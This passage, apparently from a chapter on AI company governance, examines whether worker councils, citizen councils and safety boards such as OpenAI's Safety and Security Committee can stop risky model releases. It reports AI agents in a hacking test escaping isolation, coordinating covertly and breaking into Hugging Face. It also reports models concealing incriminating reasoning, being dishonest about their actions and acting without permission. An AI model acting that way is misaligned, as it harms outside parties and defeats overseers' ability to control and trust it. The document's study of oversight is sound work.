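Paying staff mainly in cash would avoid the problem, but young companies rarely have enough. The chapter discusses special bonds that could raise the cash, including some that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission, but few investors may want to buy these bonds. Anthropic and OpenAI can now raise far more money than a typical start-up, so they could offer more cash, though a researcher who expects the share price to double would probably prefer the shares.

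The most promising change is to add voters who do not gain from growth, such as the contractors who label data and check models' answers. They see a lot of harmful material and seldom own shares. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work wants companies to identify such workers throughout their supply chains and eventually include them in elections. With one vote per person, they could outnumber the engineers, but a company can end a contractor's work much more easily than it can dismiss a German worker director.

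The Collective Intelligence Project proposes councils of experts and ordinary citizens, with rotating members. A council might advise the company, make binding decisions or hold a seat on the board. Its members could not threaten to stop work, and they would know less than staff. But they would face the same risks as the public and have no share in the profits.

A company could require majorities of both its staff and the council before it released a model that crossed a set danger threshold. Under Ferreras's original design, both chambers could approve a hazardous decision that enriched investors and workers. The council could still refuse such a release, and employees could tell it what managers had left out. The company should choose council members by lot or let an outside body choose them, since managers could otherwise fill the council with friends. It would also have to show both groups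 the test results early enough for them to vote before the launch.

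## Can a safety board stop a release?

A safety board, a small body that reviews risky AI work, can decide faster than employees or citizens, who would need time to study a model before voting on it. A company can also choose board members who understand the technology. But most safety boards have only been able to give advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is unusual among AI companies' boards because it can halt a release that the chief executive has approved. It has asked for delays, but there is no public case of it stopping a model that managers were determined to release.

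### Advice, consultation and a veto

Managers can ignore an advisory board, or never consult it. If they are required to consult a board, they must show it the evidence and wait for an answer, but they still make the decision. A board with a veto can forbid the release.

Suppose a test on Monday shows that a model due out on Friday can break into hospital computers. An advisory board might learn of the problem only from the newspapers. A board that managers must consult would hear about it that week and could object in writing. The objection might worry managers, who could later have to explain themselves in court. A board with a veto could stop the release.

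Even a veto works only if the board uses it in time. If its members can't meet before the planned launch, the release goes ahead. A company could instead require the board's approval for any launch above a set danger level. Managers would then have a good reason to give the board the evidence early, because a late decision would delay the launch.

### What a board needs before it can refuse

A board has to see test results weeks before a launch, because by the final days the company may have announced a date and promised the model to customers. Most members have other jobs, so they need technical staff who can rerun a test for them. Otherwise they have to rely on managers' summaries. The board also needs its own budget so that it doesn't have to ask managers for money to check their work.

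Members also need protection from dismissal, since a chief executive who can replace them can appoint people more likely to approve the release. Managers must not be able to reverse the board's decision or avoid it by releasing nearly the same model under another name.

The board's staff and budget would be cheap compared with the delays it could order. Ten researchers costing $1 million a year each, plus $10 million for outside tests, would come to $20 million. A product that brings in $500 million a month earns that in a little over a day.

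### Early boards at Google, DeepMind and Microsoft

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google abolished the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council could only have given advice, and Google could close it without anyone's consent.

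The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had tried to get something stronger. When Google bought the company in 2014, it promised them an ethics board. Google never published the members' names, and the board reportedly met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. By then Google had owned DeepMind for seven years and was paying for its research, so the founders had much less to bargain with than before the sale.

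Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board came closer to a real veto, because it was supposed to approve powerful models before their release. But Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety worker, discussed the deployment at the trial. She did not think the model was very risky, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one of OpenAI's directors had learned of the launch from an employee, after a long OpenAI board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

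Musk's lawyer also raised the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, alleging that Altman had released the model without one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's governance expert, David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct. The jury never ruled on the allegation. The Indian launch is better evidence, and it shows that an approval requirement does little if managers can skip it without the directors noticing.

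### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has shown that a company can give a board secure funding and some binding power. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for their decisions about content. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

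The board can only recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must respond but need not adopt them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised Meta for acting hastily. The board also cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model.

Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board is weak evidence that a company would accept a ruling that cost it billions, because restoring or removing one post usually costs Meta almost nothing. The trust that funds the Oversight Board is still a useful model, because a safety board funded the same way could hire its own experts without asking managers for the money.

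### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as a committee of the board, with Altman among its members. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's safety concerns. It is now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

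A new model goes through four steps:

1. Staff test it for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards while it is still under development.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards.
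3. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains.
4. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can require changes or halt the release.

Altman can therefore overrule the advisory group, but the committee can overrule him. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The interview gives weapons of mass destruction and harm to users' mental health as examples.

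The committee is less independent of management than its powers suggest. Three of its four members in September 2024 (Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman) sat on both boards in June 2026. If all four are still on the committee, Kolter and the newest member, Paul Christiano, need the support of one of those three to form a majority of the five members.

All the members are part-time and, as far as Not For Private Gain could tell, have no staff of their own. Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Those people work for the managers whom the committee is supposed to check, and the managers can reorganise them. One group Kolter listed, the Preparedness team, monitored catastrophic risks. OpenAI dissolved it in August and gave its duties to other teams, according to the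 OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those teams may do the work just as well, but a committee without its own staff depends heavily on how managers organise that work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules to meet California and EU law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says these overlap with the older framework and that the company will keep using both. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer rules are weaker. They mostly cover models that OpenAI releases to others, whereas the older framework also covers models it uses internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer rules, so the committee may be the main check on promises that appear only in the older framework.

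### Has the committee ever used its power?

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said that OpenAI had not resisted. Six months earlier, when the Associated Press asked whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

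The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever managers send it. But OpenAI has not identified the models, the dangers or the length of the delays. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be very different from a three-month halt that let a competitor take the lead. Kolter's description also does not make clear whether the committee ordered the delays or requested them and managers agreed.

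It is also unclear whether either delay came after October 2025, when the agreements with the states took effect. The committee could already delay releases before then, so it may never have formally used the stronger powers the states secured.

Managers may cooperate because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything very expensive. OpenAI has a fair reason for some secrecy, since describing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But once the danger has passed, it could still name each delayed model and say how long the delay lasted.

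### Releasing one model and shelving another

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with a Critical rating for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the rating. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later.

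The obvious question for the committee was how OpenAI could judge whether its precautions were good enough without a standard written beforehand. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not yet set out safeguards for Critical models, as Not For Private Gain had pointed out. OpenAI had also found that the new model was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). But the model was less likely to break safety restrictions in most tests, and OpenAI had added more monitoring, so an independent committee could reasonably have approved it. OpenAI's announcements do not mention the committee, and nobody outside the company knows what it asked for.

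A few weeks later OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*).

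OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, but the company has not said who made the final decision. The committee might have demanded the decision, supported it or only heard about it. The decision can't have been one of Kolter's two formal requests, because he had testified four months earlier.

Shelving the model was a sacrifice, since it was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new product to offer. An unreliable agent might also have annoyed customers and hurt sales, and OpenAI's executives were about to meet President Trump amid public concern about AI misbehaviour. An ordinary company might have made the same choice. The decision shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release when managers accept the results, but not what would happen if managers rejected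 them.

### Who could have stopped the July break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

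The warning signs had begun weeks earlier. Dates from Not For Private Gain and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show when someone could have intervened:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
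| 5 July | The security team opened an investigation after the agents had crashed an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents were behind the attack, four days after Hugging Face had announced it |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI has not named the people who let the tests continue in June or restarted them in July. It admits that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand how widely the agents had been communicating. The people deciding whether to continue did not know that a team had seen an agent on the message board in May.

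A veto over releases would not have helped because, according to OpenAI (2026), the model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The committee also oversees safety during development, so its role might have covered the tests. But it would have needed to know about them, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July.

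The committee's known involvement began after the attack. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. The findings OpenAI published in August do not mention the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee asked for the two-week pause in some of the company's most advanced training, or whether it had to approve the restart.

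Five part-time directors can't fairly be expected to supervise every test, but they could have required staff to report any escape from a test environment to them within a day and to get their permission before repeating the test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It makes sense for staff to pause a run, because they can act in minutes, and for a committee to decide whether it is safe to restart. OpenAI has not said whether its own committee will make that decision.

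Members of Congress found OpenAI's account inadequate. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that its response to his questions was insufficient because the company had not released the agents' logs.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against people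 who unreasonably interfere with rights everyone shares, such as public safety. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

A court has yet to rule on these allegations. Still, Bonta had accepted the committee as a safeguard just over a year earlier, and by suing he showed that he did not want to leave the matter to it. That doesn't necessarily mean he thinks the committee failed, because it can order changes inside OpenAI but can't punish the company or get compensation for anyone the company harmed.

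The committee has taken no known public position on the lawsuit. OpenAI's leaders meet regularly with the attorney general's office, but what they have said there is not public. If the case continues, the state could demand the committee's minutes and the messages that managers sent it. The lawsuit may therefore reveal more about whether the committee works than OpenAI has chosen to publish, just as Musk's lawsuit produced Kolter's testimony about the two delays.

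### How do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compare?

None of these three companies is known to have a body outside management that can forbid the release of a model:

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal review bodies and Google's executives | The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose founders hold about half the votes |
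| Meta | Senior managers | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg controls with about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | Managers under Elon Musk | SpaceX, the parent company, which Musk controls |

Google DeepMind's internal councils include senior scientists who understand the models and see test results early. They have much of the expertise that OpenAI's committee seems to lack. But they work for Google, whose executives can reorganise them, as they did in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another Google laboratory.

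Meta and xAI rely on managers to follow the company's own safety rules. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. xAI's rules from the same year make particular employees responsible for particular risks. Either company could hold back a dangerous model, but nobody outside management has a clear right to make it do so. At the Musk trial, Campbell acknowledged that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, although she called this her "speculative opinion". In January 2026, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok under pressure from the public and from regulators in several countries, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real women.

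Anthropic falls between these companies and OpenAI, because its trustees can advise on safety and choose directors but have no known veto over a model's release.

### Designing a board that can refuse

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), published before OpenAI's committee existed, identifies five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper offers options rather than one ideal design. OpenAI has since made all five choices, and its experience suggests which are hardest to get right.

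A company can now give a board binding power without scaring away investors, as OpenAI did. But the July break-in shows that overseeing releases alone is not enough. A company should also need the board's approval to run its most dangerous internal tests and to restart any test in which a model has escaped. Employees should be able to report directly to board members, because managers may not recognise a warning or have reasons to play it down.

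Schuett and colleagues' question about resources also looks more important now. OpenAI must give its foundation the staff it reasonably needs, so the committee could ask for its own technical team. With five researchers who had direct access to test results, Kolter and Christiano could check a manager's claim within days. The public cannot now tell whether they could check such a claim at all.

The legal structure is harder to get right, because if a board stops a model worth billions, managers may try to replace its members or persuade a higher body to overrule them. OpenAI has not published the document that defines its committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell whether the foundation's full board could reverse a halt. If it could, the directors who sit on both boards would make the final decision. Fixed terms and a rule that only a court could overturn a halt would make the committee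 much stronger.

A board with that much power could make serious mistakes. It might block a model that would have helped defenders find flaws in their software, or keep demanding tests because no member wants to be blamed for approving a release. A company could let the board halt a release for 60 days on its own judgement, then require it to justify any extension in writing to an outside technical reviewer. Managers would have time to fix the problem, but they could not simply wait for the board to back down.
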